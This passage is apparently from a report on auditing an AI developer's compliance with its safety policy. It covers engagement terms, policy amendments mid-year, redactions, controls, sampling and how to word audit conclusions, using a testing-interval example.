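The auditor should first copy every text in scope. For Anthropic, that would include the policy, its changelog, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the Risk Reports and any separate promises the parties want to cover. It should also include the internal list of controls and any written interpretations of the policy. The auditor can record each file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. When the company adopts a new version, the auditor adds it and keeps the old one. The terms should state that keeping a copy preserves evidence and does not make that version apply to the whole year.

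The company should tell the auditor about a planned amendment when a draft reaches the people who can formally propose it. If the auditor learns of the amendment only when it is published, the company may already have switched off the old safeguard. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy each lasted 27 days, which leaves little time to arrange tests.

An auditor given early notice of changes may start advising on the drafts, and would then have to audit rules they had helped to write. The terms should let the auditor read drafts but not comment on them. This restriction matters even more for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun giving a METR team this kind of access and has a separate partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) suggests that embedded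 evaluators could verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for their access or reporting.

#### Amendments during fieldwork

Fieldwork is the stage in which the auditor gathers evidence. It often continues after the audit period ends, so the terms should cover amendments in both phases. A short clause would be enough:

> The auditor will judge each act by the version of the commitments in force on the day it happened, subject to any published transitional terms. An amendment that takes effect after the audit period will not change a finding, but the auditor will mention it if readers need to know about it.

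The parties should also agree how much extra time and money the auditor will get if the company amends its policy. Otherwise the company could rewrite the policy in November and leave the auditor to test two sets of rules with a budget meant for one.

#### Access, redactions and withdrawal

Besides drafts and dated approvals, the auditor should be able to see internal reports of possible noncompliance. Anthropic has to document its findings on each report and update its board every quarter. These records could show whether staff were confused about which rule applied after an amendment. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or think speaking up will change nothing, so the terms should also allow confidential interviews.

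A company has good reason to protect secrets but should not be able to suppress a finding. For METR's review in the spring, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication altogether. It made no redactions, and METR said it wanted to move away from general vetoes. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR needed that right, because its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

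A compliance report should need fewer redactions, because details such as a test being three days late are rarely trade secrets. The terms should give the company no veto and should bar it from redacting the result, the dates or the wording of any rule it has already published.

The auditor should be free to withdraw if the company hides an amendment, backdates an approval, alters records or insists on a narrower scope without good reason. The terms should let the auditor announce and explain the withdrawal, because otherwise the company could quietly hire someone else. If records are missing for innocent reasons, the auditor should give no conclusion on the affected rule rather than withdraw, since withdrawing would deprive readers of every other finding.

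### Turning a policy into testable controls

Homewood and colleagues offer three levels of ambition for a compliance review, and a company can mix them.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | Structural documents | Structural and procedural documents, and staff interviews | All four tiers, including technical evidence |
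| Method | Grade the policy as written | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result, and share a summary privately | Publish a summary, and share details privately |
| Response to breaches | No delay to other work | Hold back some work, such as a release, until the company complies in a few key areas | The same, for a broader set of key areas |
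| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version works poorly for a year with several amendments. Board minutes may show when directors approved a new rule, but not when staff started following it. A company that chooses when the audit happens could wait until it had repealed an awkward rule, though this would not help if the audit still covered the months before the repeal. Announcing only that a review took place doesn't tell readers which rules the reviewer applied. Even a one-line public result should name the versions and dates covered.

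If a company breaks a rule and has promised to delay a release until it complies, it could become compliant by deleting the rule. The engagement terms should state whether withdrawing a rule is enough to end the delay, and the auditor should record the breach as "rule withdrawn", not "fixed".

#### What to redo after an amendment

For the developer that extends its testing interval from three months to six on 1 September, the list of controls might look like this:

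| Item | What the auditor does after the amendment |
|---|---|
| Objective: no model goes longer than the stated interval without a test | Change the interval from 1 September |
| Control: a program calculates the next deadline | Check the new setting and when someone changed it |
| Control: staff get a reminder two weeks before the deadline | Check that the reminder moved with the deadline |
| Control: a manager signs and dates each finished test | Nothing new, since one sample can cover the year |
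| Evidence about tests before 1 September | Keep it and judge it by the old interval |

If nobody updated the program, staff would get a harmless reminder in September for a test now due in January. If the company had shortened the interval instead, the same oversight could make staff miss the new deadline.

Designing new controls may not be worthwhile for a rule that lasts only a few weeks. The auditor could grade a short-lived rule directly against its wording and save detailed controls for duties that stay the same. A process maturity scale is less useful here, because it measures how well defined a company's processes are and how consistently the company follows them. A developer could stay at the third of five levels, "defined and managed", while doubling the time between tests. Homewood and colleagues think such scales probably go beyond what a compliance review needs.

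The auditor should also draw a separate sample for each period in which the rule or the control differed. If an auditor instead checks a daily control on ten days chosen independently at random from the whole year, the chance of missing a version that lasted 27 days is (1 − 27/365)^10, or about 46%.

### Choosing a form of conclusion

In the testing example, the developer ran one test on 3 July, three days late under the three-month rule. Its next test, on 31 December, was on time under the new six-month rule but would have been 89 days late under the old one. The auditor could report this in several ways.

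| Form | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conclusion for each part of the period | The rule changed during the year | Can make a report long |
| Results under both old and new text | Readers want to compare years | Readers may mistake a comparison for a breach |
| Unqualified conclusion with a paragraph on the change | The company followed every version | Readers may skip the paragraph |
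| Qualified conclusion | The company complied apart from a specific breach | Can hide the change if used alone |
| No conclusion | Evidence is missing or the rule is untestable | Tells readers little about what happened |

A single qualified conclusion that the developer complied all year, except for one test that was three days late, would be accurate but would leave out that the developer had doubled the interval. Separate conclusions make the change hard to miss, and the auditor can still qualify the first one.

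The report needs only one conclusion for each distinct form of a commitment, even if that form appears in several versions of the policy. Suppose a policy has 40 commitments and six versions applied during the year. If 30 commitments never changed and ten changed once, the auditor needs 50 conclusions instead of 240. A summary at the top can list the breaches and the commitments that changed.

Results under both texts work best as extra information. If the auditor gave them the same weight as the main finding, the company could quote whichever result it preferred, and a critic could describe the December test as a breach.

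A qualified conclusion may seem harsh for a three-day delay. The auditor could treat a delay that short as too minor to affect the conclusion and mention it only in the detailed findings, but the parties should agree on any such tolerance before they know the results.

### Sample wording for the testing example

The auditor could combine separate conclusions with a short comparison:

> From 1 January to 31 August, the policy required a test within three months of the previous one. The company complied, except that it completed the test due by 30 June on 3 July. From 1 September to 31 December, the policy required a test within six months of the previous one. The company complied, completing its last test on 31 December. Under the earlier three-month interval, that test would have been due by 3 October. This comparison is for information and does not indicate a breach.

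Now suppose the developer had run its second test on 30 June and its third on 15 December. It would have met every deadline, so the auditor could give an unqualified conclusion and draw attention to the change:

> The company completed every test within the interval in force at the time. On 1 September, it extended that interval from three months to six. The test on 15 December was on time under the new interval but would have been 76 days late under the old one. The auditor's conclusion is not qualified in this respect.

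If the company had lost its records when it moved to new software in September, the auditor might have no reliable dates for the earlier tests:

> The company could not provide dated records of tests before 1 September. The auditor therefore gives no conclusion on the testing interval for 1 January to 31 August.

The missing records should affect the conclusion for the rest of the year only if the auditor needs them to calculate a later deadline. The auditor needs them here because the December deadline depends on the date of the previous test. If no other evidence establishes that date, the auditor cannot reach a conclusion on the later period either.

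### Whether to report that a change weakened the policy

Some auditors would object that a compliance reviewer has no mandate to call a change a weakening, because that is a judgement about adequacy. A longer testing interval might improve safety by giving staff time to run better tests, as Anthropic argued in 2024. The reviewer may also lack the expertise to judge. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms low on AI expertise. They rate AI evaluation firms high, but those firms have no experience of compliance reviews. A company that expected criticism of its policy choices might also narrow the next review or not commission one.

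But an auditor can mislead readers by not mentioning a change. If a company gets a second clean report in a row only because it relaxed a rule, knowing this could alter the reader's view. A general statement that the review did not cover adequacy would not help much, because it would not tell the reader that anything had changed.

The auditor can avoid most of this difficulty by reporting whether a rule became less demanding, without judging whether the company became less safe. A new rule is less demanding if it allows everything the old rule allowed and also something the old rule prohibited. An auditor with no expertise in AI risk can establish that the six-month interval meets this test, because any schedule that satisfies a three-month limit also satisfies a six-month one, but not the reverse.

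Some amendments fail this test in both directions. Anthropic's revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covers some models that the old one did not, and seems to leave out others that the old one covered. The auditor should then call the rule "changed" and give an example of each kind of case. The auditor also should not say whether a rewrite such as version 3.0, which removed duties to pause and added duties to disclose, is weaker overall. That would require deciding how much each duty matters, which is an adequacy judgement.

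Many readers will still take "less demanding" to mean "less safe". The auditor can reduce this risk by printing the company's reason for the change next to the comparison, without endorsing that reason. If the company wants to show readers that the new rule is just as safe, it can commission an adequacy review from someone with the right expertise.

The engagement terms should require this comparison for every amendment that affects a rule in scope, including those that make a rule stricter. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors who want to keep a large client may be too lenient. If the comparison were optional, the company would know that the auditor had chosen to include it each time.
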